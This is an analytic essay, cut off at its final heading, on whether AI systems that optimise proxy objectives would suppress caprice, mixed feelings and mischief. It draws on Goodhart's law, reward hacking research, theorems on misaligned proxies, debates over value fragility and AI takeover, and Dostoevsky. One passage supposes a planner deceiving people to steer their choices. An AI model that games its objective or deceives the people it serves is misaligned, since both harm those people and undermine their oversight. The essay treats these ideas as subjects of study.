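# Whether a society optimised by AI would suppress human contradiction and irrationality

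## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help time traffic lights, sort hospital patients by urgency and decide who gets a loan. In these jobs, a system compares the available options and picks the one that scores best on some measure. As institutions hand over more of these decisions, philosophers, political scientists and essayists have begun to ask what would happen to the parts of human life that fit badly with any measure, such as changes of mind, mixed feelings, pranks and stubbornness. The worry is older than computers. The Rough Type essay *Re-engineering humanity* names Max Weber and Martin Heidegger among the thinkers who described how a narrowly instrumental view of existence shapes people's understanding of themselves and the societies they create.

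The strongest form of the fear is that a society that let AI systems run its affairs by maximising a measure would have no reason to keep what the measure left out, which would probably include contradiction and whim. On this view, the society might be healthy, rich and orderly, but its members would still have lost, perhaps without noticing, something that made their lives human, or worth living.

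The opposing view consists of two different replies. One is that designers can instruct an AI system to leave room for these traits, as they can for anything else. The other is that many of the traits are flaws that cause a good deal of misery, and that a system that gradually removed them would benefit people.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) is one of the best-known statements of the first side. She recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, at a conference in September 2023 why researchers call AI "superhuman" when it has no empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence. Bengio responded by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. By her account, he looked for common ground later in the session, but the exchange convinced her that their real disagreement was about human beings. Bengio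 defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance at economically valuable work. Vallor argues that such definitions exclude from intelligence anything that is not a task. She considers playing with one's child and making a work of art intelligent, and thinks anyone who treats either as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong.

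Vallor is concerned that people will accept a way of talking that leads them to rate themselves as slow and faulty machines. She does not predict that AI rulers will abolish contradiction. *The AI Mirror*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes a passage from her book of the same name in which she expects people to hear repeatedly that humans are "less rational" and "less valuable" than AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes a small case of people adopting a machine's standard in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. Professional poker players began to memorise tables from solvers, programs that compute near-optimal play, and Farrell comments that the theory did more to optimise the players than the game.

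Prashant Bhushan, an Indian public interest lawyer, takes the opposite view. In The Wire, he argues that greed, hate, envy and the desire for power have brought humanity close to ruin, and that even love and empathy often get in the way of intelligent behaviour. In his view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would have no emotions and might therefore govern more justly.

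### Optimisation, objective and proxy

Optimisation means choosing the available option that scores highest on a stated measure, called the objective. When a city times its traffic lights, the options are the possible schedules of red and green, and the objective might be the negative of total vehicle delay, so that less delay gives a higher score.

Pittsburgh has installed Surtrac, an adaptive traffic signal system in which a computer at each junction works through scheduling options and adjusts the signals every second. Down To Earth's *Signals of change* credits it with cutting travel time by 25 per cent and waits at intersections by 40 per cent. But pedestrians and cyclists noticed that they were waiting longer. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* attributes this to the system collecting its data mainly through cameras that watch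 vehicles. The city presumably wanted to move people quickly and fairly. Vehicle delay served as a proxy for that, meaning a measurable objective that stands in for what people care about. The Journal's *The big AI worry may not be that it betrays us* gives another example, a hospital scheduling system set to minimise waiting times, which may learn that patients with complex conditions get in the way of that goal.

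Engineers can change the objective. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), the score falls as more people are delayed, whether they are in cars, on buses or waiting to cross, so a stationary bus with thirty passengers counts as much as thirty stationary cars with only a driver in each. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller timed signals for pedestrians and vehicles together. At doubled demand, the average pedestrian waited 2.0 seconds, compared with 6.0 under fixed-cycle signals, and the average vehicle waited 20.5 seconds, compared with 42.6. Some of the gain may simply come from using signals that adapt. The two groups also do not always benefit together. Of the three AI controllers in *Enhancing Urban Traffic Flow*, the one that reduced vehicle stops the most also made pedestrians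 wait substantially longer.

Somebody has to decide whose time matters before the optimiser runs. 1News' *AI powered traffic lights trialled but who gets priority* (2026) describes a school junction at 8:30 in the morning with a queue of cars, a full bus, children waiting to cross and a cyclist. That decision also affects how people behave later, since signals that always favour cars give residents a reason to keep driving.

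### Three senses of "rational"

People on both sides call the optimised society "rational", but they do not always mean the same thing. Instrumental rationality means taking effective means to one's ends, whatever the ends are, so a burglar who plans carefully can be rational in this sense. Bultheel (2026), reviewing Benjamin Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, uses roughly this sense when he describes a rational decision as a quasi-mathematical one that aims to optimise some benefit. Rationality can also mean coherence, which requires that a person's preferences fit together. A coherent person never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a third, reflective sense, a person is rational if their ends would survive hard thought about them. Someone's desire for fame fails this test if they ask themselves why they want it and find only envy of a brother.

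What there is to fear depends on what "rational" means. If it means instrumentally rational, or good at achieving a given goal, a rational society could still be full of pranks and whims, because somebody could give the system that goal. The fear is then about which goals are chosen, and perhaps also about what people become when their surroundings make the same response sensible every time. Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger use online contracts as an example in a passage from their book *Re-Engineering Humanity*, reproduced in Linux Journal's *Engineers vs. Re-engineering*. Hardly anyone gains by reading the terms, so everyone clicks "I agree", and people end up "perfectly rational, but also perfectly predictable and ultimately programmable".

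If "rational" means coherent, inconsistency itself is a defect, and the fear is of pressure on people to be more consistent than they are. *After Intelligence* expresses this fear, arguing that governments in both the United States and China are asking optimising systems to do what political settlement used to do, and that those systems require more coherence than humans can supply. Bhushan welcomes the prospect. He argues that a wise person would not have contradictory desires, and that a stable society is one in which people's aspirations are "largely aligned".

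In the reflective sense, the case against optimisation is partly a defence of reason. Marichal (2026), in *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?*, starts from Kant's idea that human beings are ends in themselves, able to reflect on their condition or group membership and to change it. He argues that algorithms interfere with this ability by anticipating people's desires, possibly before people know them. It would be odd to call the ability irrational. The danger he points towards is a system that reflects on someone's behalf. One form this could take is preference correction, which replaces what people choose with what they would supposedly choose if they made no mistakes.

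Bhushan's article uses all three senses without marking the changes. His superintelligence is rational first because it solves problems, then because it harmonises its objectives, and then because it questions the goals its makers gave it. By the end it reshapes human psychology to make people less selfish. A reader could accept that it is good at solving problems and still ask what qualifies it to do the rest.

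### The traits the claim runs together

"Contradiction and irrationality" covers at least five things. Caprice is choosing something because one wills it, even against one's own interest, as when a man who is already late takes the long way home because his phone recommended the short one. Dostoevsky is its most famous defender. Preferences are inconsistent when, for example, a diner would choose fish over pasta, pasta over steak and steak over fish. Value conflict is sincerely holding two values when no choice can fully honour both, as when a nurse's patients and her own child need her on the same evening. Mischief includes minor rule-breaking, teasing, open eccentricity and pranks such as putting a traffic cone on a statue's head. Emotion includes mixed feelings, such as a mother's pride and grief on the day her daughter leaves home.

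Only the diner is irrational by definition, and only in the sense of coherence. The man who takes the long way home looks instrumentally irrational, but if his aim was to defy the phone, his route served it well. The nurse may rank her options consistently and still regret what she gives up. The students break a rule by putting a cone on a statue, but doing so can take careful planning. Bhushan regards emotion as an obstacle to intelligence, but also observes that when people keep asking why they want something, the answers often end in an emotion. Removing emotion might therefore leave instrumental reasoning with no goal to serve.

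"Essential" is ambiguous too. A trait can be essential in a defining sense, so that beings without it would not be human, or in an evaluative sense, so that life is worse without it. In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger are close to the defining sense when they look for capabilities that separate humans from "simple machines", which are idealised machines that are programmed and fully predictable. Marichal's title question also concerns the defining sense. He writes that if algorithms can know us, then humanity is an engineering problem, and on that view the most idiosyncratic person is only a harder case. An example that Vallor borrows from the philosopher Albert Borgmann illustrates the evaluative sense. People who gave up cooking when the microwave arrived were still human, but they lost a creative and social practice.

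A trait can also be characteristic of human beings without being worth keeping. Envy and the love of power, for example, may be as characteristic of them as play is.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the fear can take the form of an argument:

1. AI systems that maximise a stated objective come to make society's decisions.
2. The objective omits these traits or counts them as costs.
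3. A strong optimiser removes what its objective omits or penalises.
4. The traits are essential or valuable.

Therefore such a society suppresses something of worth.

The conclusion is about worth, so premise 4 must be true in the evaluative sense; it isn't enough for a trait to be distinctively human. Premises 2, 3 and 4 must also be true of the same trait. If optimisation threatened only inconsistent preferences, and only value conflict were worth keeping, each premise could seem true even though nothing of worth would be lost.

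Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) reject premise 1 in *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that AGI offers no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Recht gives a related reason for doubt in a book passage quoted by Farrell, which says that mathematical rationality has "sweet spots" where it does remarkable things, but is best suited to a limited range of problems. The traffic lights are a modest example. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Google's AI system for signals does not come close to replacing human decisions in traffic engineering.

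Some of the support for premise 2 comes from *The Real War of the Century*, an opinion piece by Couto for the Brownstone Institute. He writes that institutions have always struggled with people who are "inconsistent, emotional, slow, and sometimes disobedient", and that algorithms offer the prospect of predictability. People who think AI can accommodate these traits reject the premise. An objective that once ignored pedestrians can be revised to include them, and some proposed AI systems would leave room for changes of mind and unresolved conflicts. Vallor's own remedy partly fits this view, because she would keep AI for tasks such as tax forms and environmental cleanup but make optimisation secondary to "humane capabilities" in schools, the economy and culture.

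Some people who share the fear also give reasons to reject premise 3. Borgmann held that people feel the loss of a practice most when a technology has nearly replaced it, and that they then begin to reclaim it, as they did with cooking. *After Intelligence* predicts that meaning will retreat to families, localities, faiths and other small communities that can absorb imperfection without collapsing. On either account, optimisation may remove a trait from the institutions it governs but not from human life.

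Bhushan disputes premise 4. He accepts, and even hopes, that a superintelligence will take control of society and reduce contradiction among human desires, and he thinks this would make people better off.

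## Why optimisation removes what its objective leaves out

Premise 3 is that a strong optimiser removes whatever its objective penalises or omits. The claim about penalties is easy to accept. If a council scores a security system by how few pranks happen in the town centre, every prank lowers the score, so the system will prevent pranks if it can. It is less obvious why a system would remove something its designers never mentioned.

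### A town with 100 hours

Suppose a town has 100 hours a week to divide among output (x), safety (y) and idle play (z). Its people care about all three, and the true value of a timetable to them is √x + √y + √z, so each extra hour spent on an activity adds less than the hour before. At present the town spends 40 hours on output, 40 on safety and 20 on play, for a value of 17.12.

The town then hands the timetable to an AI planner. Output and safety are easy to measure and play is not, so the planner's objective is only √x + √y. It assigns 50 hours to output, 50 to safety and none to play. Its score rises from 12.65 to 14.14, while the true value falls from 17.12 to 14.14. The planner cuts play only because those 20 hours add nothing to its score until they are moved to output or safety.

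| Output / safety / play (hours) | Planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 / 90 | 4.47 | 13.96 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 8.94 | 16.69 |
| about 33 each | 11.55 | 17.32 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 12.65 | 17.12 |
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 13.42 | 16.58 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The planner's score rises all the way down the table, but the true value peaks at about 33 hours each and then falls. A town that started with 60 hours of play would gain from the planner's first changes, and one that started with 90 would end up slightly better off even with no play. Most of the damage comes from the last cuts, since going from 20 hours of play to 10 lowers the true value by 0.54 and going from 10 to none lowers it by 2.44.

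### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the same thing happens in a much wider class of cases. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited shared resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

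Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute will be at its lowest level. The proof is that if an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise a named attribute, and get a higher score. The world would therefore not yet be in its final state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be a bad one, as with the town that started with 90 hours of play.

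The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is usually true if each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough. The town does not meet the second condition because play cannot fall below zero hours, so its loss stops at 17 per cent of its value. For the loss to be unlimited, the town's objective would have to leave out something that can keep getting worse, such as the state of its finances.

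The result holds whichever algorithm the robot uses and whichever attributes the designers name. In the paper's example, a recommender system had four things to care about but only two in its objective, and total value eventually fell whichever two the designers chose. The result does assume that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they replace the objective at regular intervals with one that names whatever they now care about most, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. In the town, people might notice at 45/45/10 that play had become scarce and add it to the score.

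### Which traits compete

The assumption that matters most for contradiction and caprice is that they use a resource the planner's objective also needs. If the townspeople's play consisted of jokes told at work that slowed nobody down, the planner could not raise its score by stopping the jokes, but it would have no reason to protect them either. They would last until the planner changed the work for some other reason, for instance by replacing a crew of four with one person and a machine.

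Play might also raise the score if rested workers do better. The planner's objective would then be, in effect, √x + √y + ½√z, and the planner would give about 44 hours each to output and safety and 11 to play, for a true value of 16.67. It would keep play because play is useful, but only a third as much as the town would ideally have.

The traits in the first section differ a good deal in how much they compete for resources that a system could use elsewhere. A mother's mixed feelings on the day her daughter leaves home use no hours, money or road space, so an objective that leaves them out gives a system no reason to change them. The same is true of the nurse's regret about the evening she missed with her child, though perhaps not of the time she spends agonising over which duty to choose. Inconsistent preferences take up few resources until somebody has to prepare for them, as when a kitchen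 orders fish in advance for a diner who keeps changing his mind. The man who drives the long way home adds to the delay that a traffic system is trying to reduce, unless the roads are empty. Mischief nearly always competes, because someone has to spend time undoing it, for example by taking the cone down from the statue.

The pressure therefore falls mainly on behaviour that takes up other people's time or makes people harder to plan for. But other behaviour can come under pressure once it is measured. If an employer starts to score attention minute by minute, daydreaming, and perhaps grief, begins to compete with output.

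How much a system removes also depends on how much it controls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can move the world to any state that the resource allows. Pittsburgh's signal system could only change the lights, so pedestrians waited longer but still crossed. If the town's planner controlled only working hours, people could still play in the evenings.

### The German forests

The political scientist James C. Scott begins *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with a case of a narrow objective. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests for timber and the revenue it brought. Over time, foresters replaced mixed woodland with conifers, mainly Norway spruce, planted in straight rows of trees of the same age. They cleared the underbrush because it got in the way of counting and felling.

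Villagers had used the old woods for grazing, firewood, food and medicinal plants. None of this appeared in the accounts, and much of it disappeared, along with many of the insects, birds and plants that lived in the mixed woods. So far, this fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because spruce and undergrowth compete for the same ground.

What followed goes beyond the model, because the foresters eventually damaged even the timber output they were measuring. That output depended on parts of the forest that the measure left out. The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it was living on soil that the old forest had built up. Later generations did worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that output fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Trees of one species and age were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters tried to replace some of what they had removed, with nesting boxes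 for birds and specially raised ant colonies.

The economist Brad DeLong argued in a review that Scott's book largely repeats Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning without admitting the debt. Critics also object that Scott chose schemes that failed, when similar counting and standardising helped states run vaccination campaigns and provide clean water. The forest case is less one-sided than it looks, because some of the woodland was in poor condition before the foresters arrived, and the new plantations did produce timber. Foresters also corrected themselves. In 1886 Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, published a book in favour of mixed forests.

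Timber therefore declined partly because foresters knew too little. A forester who understood the soil and planned a century ahead would have kept some undergrowth to help the spruce grow. Better knowledge would have helped the villagers less, because the spruce could grow without anyone grazing goats or gathering firewood in the forest.

### Goodhart's law

The foresters' timber figures are an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Holmström and Milgrom showed a similar effect in employment in 1991, where people who do several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI systems.

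This problem arises when developers train chatbots on people's ratings, since a rating given in a controlled setting is only a proxy for what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimisation as the case where optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and then worsens it, as in the town's table. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, more pressure on the proxy either steadily helps, steadily hurts, or helps up to a single point and then hurts.

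How bad things get after that depends on the proxy's errors. If an employer hires the highest scorers on a test and marking errors are small, the top scorer is probably very good. But if a few applicants receive wildly inflated marks, a stricter employer will hire a larger share of people because of marking errors, and the top scorer may be no better than an average applicant. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form in which it does harm.

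*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that over-optimisation does not occur if very large errors are rare enough and the errors are unrelated to true value. However, Gao and colleagues had found over-optimisation in experiments with small reward models, the programs that predict people's ratings during training, even though very large errors do seem to be rare enough in such models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this to a relation between the errors and true value, since answers that earn inflated scores may also tend to have features that people dislike.

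The mechanism matters for premise 3. When the proxy's errors are unrelated to a trait, optimising hard leaves the trait roughly where chance would put it. Removing the trait requires another mechanism, such as the competition for hours in the town.

A designer could try to put everything people care about into the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that if the objective scores only outcomes and the system pursuing it is extremely capable, the number of bits this takes is at least the product of two quantities. The first grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get closer to worthless. The second grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because the designer then has to supply more fallback options. In their example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, describing one acceptable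 outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

The size of the bound depends on the figures used. Suppose an acceptable result scores 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 even allowing for some variation, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical phone photo. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is implausible for human preferences, since anyone who knows that a town's residents hate dull festivals can guess what they think of dull parades. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number of bits required would probably still be impractically large.

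They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even an objective that carries very little information can improve on the starting point if the system optimises gently enough. The danger in their model comes from competence, and an agent that acts at random does little harm.

### Boredom and the fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an extreme version of the claim that omissions are dangerous in his 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". He did not think every omission would lead to this, but he thought several would, including leaving out boredom. Without it, people might spend eternity repeating a single, highly optimised experience.

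Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent system need not develop anything like boredom, even though it has to keep looking for better ways of doing things. Searching yields less and less as improvements become harder to find, so an ideal optimiser would explore a great deal at first and then use its best method over and over again. Humans probably evolved boredom because exploring was useful, but they now want novelty for its own sake. Superficial changes would not satisfy them. A game level with slightly different colours is still the same level, and Yudkowsky thinks people want a steady supply of things to learn.

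Boredom, like caprice, leads people to give up something that is working perfectly well, which looks like a mistake to anyone counting only results. If a system scored each experience separately by how much people enjoyed it, its objective would leave out their wish for something different.

The first commenter under the post doubted that this wish is as common as Yudkowsky supposes, arguing that plenty of people are happy to win the same way year after year and may want a new car mainly for the status. Another commenter replied that even these people would find life unbearable if it became as repetitive as a video game.

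Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a newer case that value is fragile in *No Easy Eutopia*. For example, they argue that if diversity matters morally, a future made up almost entirely of identical lives could lose almost all its value, even if each life were as good as possible for the person living it. They suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that a very low score on one greatly reduces the total.

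The town's true value is a sum, so the town keeps 83 per cent of that value after losing all its play. If the value were the product of the three numbers, it would fall from 32,000 to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard is also demanding, because they compare each future with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. They accept that many futures far short of that best would be wonderful in absolute terms.

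In *An even deeper atheism*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for fragility as an extreme case of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values may agree about familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations, where they no longer agree. The outcome that scores highest by one set may then be no better by the other than a random outcome. When an employer uses a test to choose among applicants, a random outcome is an average applicant, but when an optimiser arranges the whole universe, it is a random arrangement of matter with nobody in it.

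Carlsmith objects that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with the best experience repeated for ever, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future too. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people can trust nobody else, or even their own future selves, since reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that takes control of everything and optimises as hard as it can. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from taking control of everything. He adds that a balance of power is not enough if nobody with power cares about anything good.

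In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) gives examples of values that are not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will soon be satisfied, and can leave the rest of the world alone. An agent that cares even modestly about how things go by other people's standards may also leave those people plenty of room. He finds it unclear how hard an AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty would have to optimise before it behaved very differently from how people want.

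Carlsmith also observes that if a set of values contains contradictions, it may be unclear what optimising it would even mean. This is a problem for the whole mathematical case for premise 3. The town example assumed a single formula for true value. If the townspeople preferred play to safety, safety to output and output to play, no such formula could rank the timetables, and someone would have to settle or ignore the contradiction before the planner could begin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave to future work both the limits on human rationality and the question of how to combine different people's preferences.

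### Which problems suit optimisation

Chip design is one of the successes of mathematical optimisation described in Recht's *The Irrational Decision* (2026), according to Farrell's review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. The full design problem is far too complicated to solve, so designers made it manageable by building chips from standard cells and using simulated annealing, a search method that can find good arrangements people would not easily see. The faster chips could run more demanding optimisation programs, which helped design still faster chips.

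The simplification did little harm, because the designers knew what they wanted and could choose the parts. Other methods have their own conditions. Linear programming finds the best way to divide a limited budget, but only if the constraints are linear, which roughly means that each extra unit of an activity uses the same amount of the budget.

Human behaviour is much harder to fit into this form. The computer scientist Daphne Koller found ways to simplify poker that brought it closer to being solvable, but eventually gave up studying game theory. When she had to include people in simulations of complex systems, treating their decisions as random got her 90 per cent of the way. She came to think that, outside games, understanding uncertainty mattered more than finding the best strategy.

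If Recht is right that optimisation suits only some problems, an AI system is unlikely to find the optimal arrangement for a whole society, and the complete removal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes is also unlikely. But a system that optimises poorly can still do damage, as the Prussian and Saxon foresters did when they cleared the undergrowth based on a poor model of a forest.

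## Caprice and the wish to choose against one's own interest

The town's planner cut play because its objective didn't include play, and the natural remedy was to add it. Fyodor Dostoevsky's 1864 novella *Notes from Underground* contains an argument that this remedy fails for one human good, caprice. Dostoevsky was answering the radical journalist Nikolai Chernyshevsky, who had described a rationally organised society and expected people to be happy in it.

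### Chernyshevsky's palace

Chernyshevsky was a leading Russian nihilist. The nihilists hoped that a scientific outlook would free people from convention, family and religion (Young, 2012, *Russian thought lecture 4*). In his 1860 essay *The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy*, Chernyshevsky tried to treat morality in the spirit of the natural sciences. He argued that every human desire is for pleasure. Something is useful if it is a lasting source of pleasure, so a sunny day in St Petersburg is merely pleasant, while moving to a better climate is useful. He called "good" whatever is useful for longest. On this view, only good people are rational, and a bad person is a spendthrift who "pays thousands of rubles for things that are worth kopeks".

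This theory, which historians call rational egoism, holds that people always pursue their own advantage, and that people who understand their advantage will treat others well. The doubtful step is from lasting pleasure for oneself to the good of everybody. Chernyshevsky supports it by arguing that wealth and power are easy to lose and mostly do harm, so a person's own character is the only lasting source of benefit. He also thinks that a class which believes its interests clash with those of humanity is suffering from a "hallucination" that will destroy it, but many landowners had died rich and content.

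The characters in his novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) live by the theory. In *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped*, the literary scholar John Farrell (2023) quotes one of them, a young doctor, whose whole moral code is "Be honorable, that is, calculate carefully". In the chapter *Viéra Pavlovna's Fourth Dream*, the heroine sees the society this will produce. People live in enormous buildings of iron and glass, modelled on the Crystal Palace in London. Machines do most of the harvesting while the workers sing under a moving awning. A thousand people dine together off aluminium and glass, and they dance every evening. Her guide explains that people only had to become intelligent and stop wasting their powers to achieve all this.

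The palace is less regimented than its reputation suggests. Residents may dine privately or pay for better food. Wooden furniture survives as "little more than a caprice". Nearly everyone goes south for the cold months, but ten or twenty "originals" out of two thousand stay to see the northern autumn. About one person in a hundred prefers to live some other way, such as permanently in a city, and the guide sees no reason to interfere. Chernyshevsky allowed for odd choices but expected very few people to make them once they knew what was pleasant and profitable.

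### The argument from the underground

Dostoevsky's narrator is a retired official of forty who refuses, out of spite, to see a doctor about his liver. In chapters VII to X of Part I, he argues with imaginary "gentlemen" who hold Chernyshevsky's views and keep interrupting him.

The narrator begins with the gentlemen's list of human advantages, which he thinks they have compiled from statistical averages and economic formulas. The list includes prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace. The gentlemen believe that people behave badly only because they do not know their real interests, and that anyone who properly understood those interests would act on them. The narrator replies that people who understood their interests perfectly well have often turned away from them to seek a difficult, absurd path that nobody had forced on them. He has a friend who eloquently explains the laws of reason and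 then, within a quarter of an hour, does the exact opposite.

He infers that people want their own free choice, or caprice, "however wild it may be", more than anything on the list. He calls this the "most advantageous advantage" and thinks it matters so much because it preserves a person's individuality even when it does obvious harm.

Dostoevsky lets the gentlemen make two good replies to this. One is that people who seem to choose against their interests have made a mistake. A gambler who loses his house may have thought he would win. The narrator therefore needs a case without a mistake, and he claims there is exactly one, which is when somebody wants a stupid thing purely to have the right to want it. The driver who takes the long way home to defy his phone is a minor example.

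The other reply is that caprice is "advantage all the same". If defying the phone pleased the driver more than getting home early, he was still pursuing his advantage, and rational egoism is still true. But this defence makes the theory useless to Chernyshevsky. If "advantage" means whatever a person wants most, nobody can act against it, and the theory can't predict whether enlightened people will be kind to each other or enjoy living in the palace. If it means the items on the list, the theory does make those predictions, but the driver is a counterexample. An AI planner told to maximise people's advantage would have to choose between the same two definitions, and it could not work out what to build from "whatever they want most".

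The gentlemen expect scientists to discover the laws that govern human choice and to list every future action in tables, like tables of logarithms, after which "there will be no more incidents or adventures". The narrator objects that a person in such a world would be a piano-key or an organ-stop, a thing that sounds when somebody presses it. He doubts that such a person would go on wanting anything, since nobody would want to choose by rule. He says that if scientists proved to people that they were piano-keys, people would do something perverse to disprove it, and that if the tables listed the perverse acts too, people would go mad on purpose.

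The gentlemen then protest that they don't want to interfere with the narrator's will, only for it to agree, of its own accord, with his real interests and the laws of nature. He answers that twice two makes four without his will, so there is nothing free about agreeing to it. This seems too hasty. A woman who thinks hard about two jobs and takes the one that suits her has made her own choice, even if her sister could have told her at the start which it would be. The narrator admits that choice can agree with reason, and that this can be praiseworthy, but he cannot accept an obligation to want only what is sensible.

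He also thinks that the palace would be "frightfully dull", and that bored people will do anything. Amid general prosperity, somebody with a sarcastic face will suggest kicking the whole thing over, and will find followers. In chapter IX he adds that people enjoy building more than having built, as a chess player enjoys the game more than the end of it. Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley later built novels around such discontent. Boredom is a weaker objection to optimisation in general than caprice, though, because a planner who knew about it could supply unfinished work. Chernyshevsky's residents already have some, since they push the edge of the desert a little further south each year.

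The last image fits caprice best. The narrator says he is afraid of the crystal palace because it is indestructible and he will not be able to stick out his tongue at it, even secretly. He denies being especially fond of sticking out his tongue, and says he would gladly have it cut off if somebody could arrange things so that he lost all desire to stick it out. He complains that the gentlemen are offering him a building he can neither damage nor mock, and that they take his remaining wish to do so for an old-fashioned habit.

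### Adding free choice to the list

The narrator anticipates the obvious response, which is to add "free choice" to the list of advantages. He says that adding the missing advantage would be no great matter, except that it "does not fall under any classification". He does not explain very clearly why, but freedom is already on the gentlemen's list, so he must mean something that ordinary freedom leaves out. Whether he is right depends on what people value when they value caprice.

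People may value having options. Someone who always orders the soup may still want other dishes on the menu. An objective can include this preference, and economists have developed ways to measure freedom of choice. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom of choice they offer. Any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom, because neither involves a choice. A menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. If one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, it still does after the same new item is added to both.

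Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three conditions, though they look harmless, and it ranks menus by the number of items. With drinks, for example, tea alone ties with coffee alone, so adding juice to both means that tea and juice tie with coffee and juice. Juice alone ties with water alone, so adding coffee to both means that coffee and juice tie with coffee and water. Therefore tea and juice tie with coffee and water, and the same reasoning shows that any two menus of equal length tie. Since tea and coffee together beat tea, adding juice to both shows that three drinks beat two, and repeating this step shows that a longer menu always beats a shorter one.

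Counting options ignores what the options are. By this measure, someone who can travel by train or in a red car has no more freedom than someone who can travel in a blue car or a red one. Amartya Sen objected that a choice among three dreadful things cannot offer as much freedom as a choice among three good ones. A planner whose score included the number of options would soon exploit this weakness. It could, for instance, offer the town forty kinds of dominoes but no free evening to play them. This is another example of Goodhart's law.

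Pattanaik and Xu later suggested, roughly, counting only the options that some reasonable person might choose. This deals with Sen's dreadful menu, and probably with some of the dominoes, but it excludes the options that the narrator cares about. No reasonable person would refuse treatment for a bad liver out of spite, so under the revised rule, making treatment compulsory would not count as a loss. To protect caprice, an objective has to give some weight to options that its designers consider idiotic. Designers can do that, as Chernyshevsky in effect did when he let his originals stay for the autumn, but then they cannot use their own idea of good sense to decide which options count.

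The other possibility is that people value defying whatever somebody has planned for them. Then the list really is no help. If a man values doing something other than what is planned for his evening, following any plan deprives him of what he values. Adding "on Thursdays, ignore the plan" does not solve the problem, because on Thursdays he would be ignoring the plan as instructed.

A planner could get around this by deceiving the man. Parents sometimes forbid small children the vegetable they want them to eat, and a planner could likewise announce fish when it wanted him to choose pasta. The trick would satisfy him if he only wanted to feel defiant, but if he wanted to actually go against the planner, he would have been cheated and would be furious to find out. So a planner that is honest about its plans cannot supply defiance, and no planner can supply it to someone who cares whether it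 is real.

A planner can, however, refrain from stopping him. Defiance needs something to defy, and a heavily planned society is full of material. What the narrator fears is a palace so well made that there is no way to refuse it. For defiance, then, premise 2 is true whatever the designers do, since every plan counts departures from itself as failures, but the damage under premise 3 still depends on how much power the planner has to prevent them. (Whether a man is really defying a planner that has budgeted for his defiance is another matter.)

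Few people seem to want defiance for its own sake. Someone who defied every plan would struggle with ordinary tasks such as catching a train. More people probably want to be able to refuse a plan when it matters, and a designer can include that option like any other.

### Forecasting a contrarian

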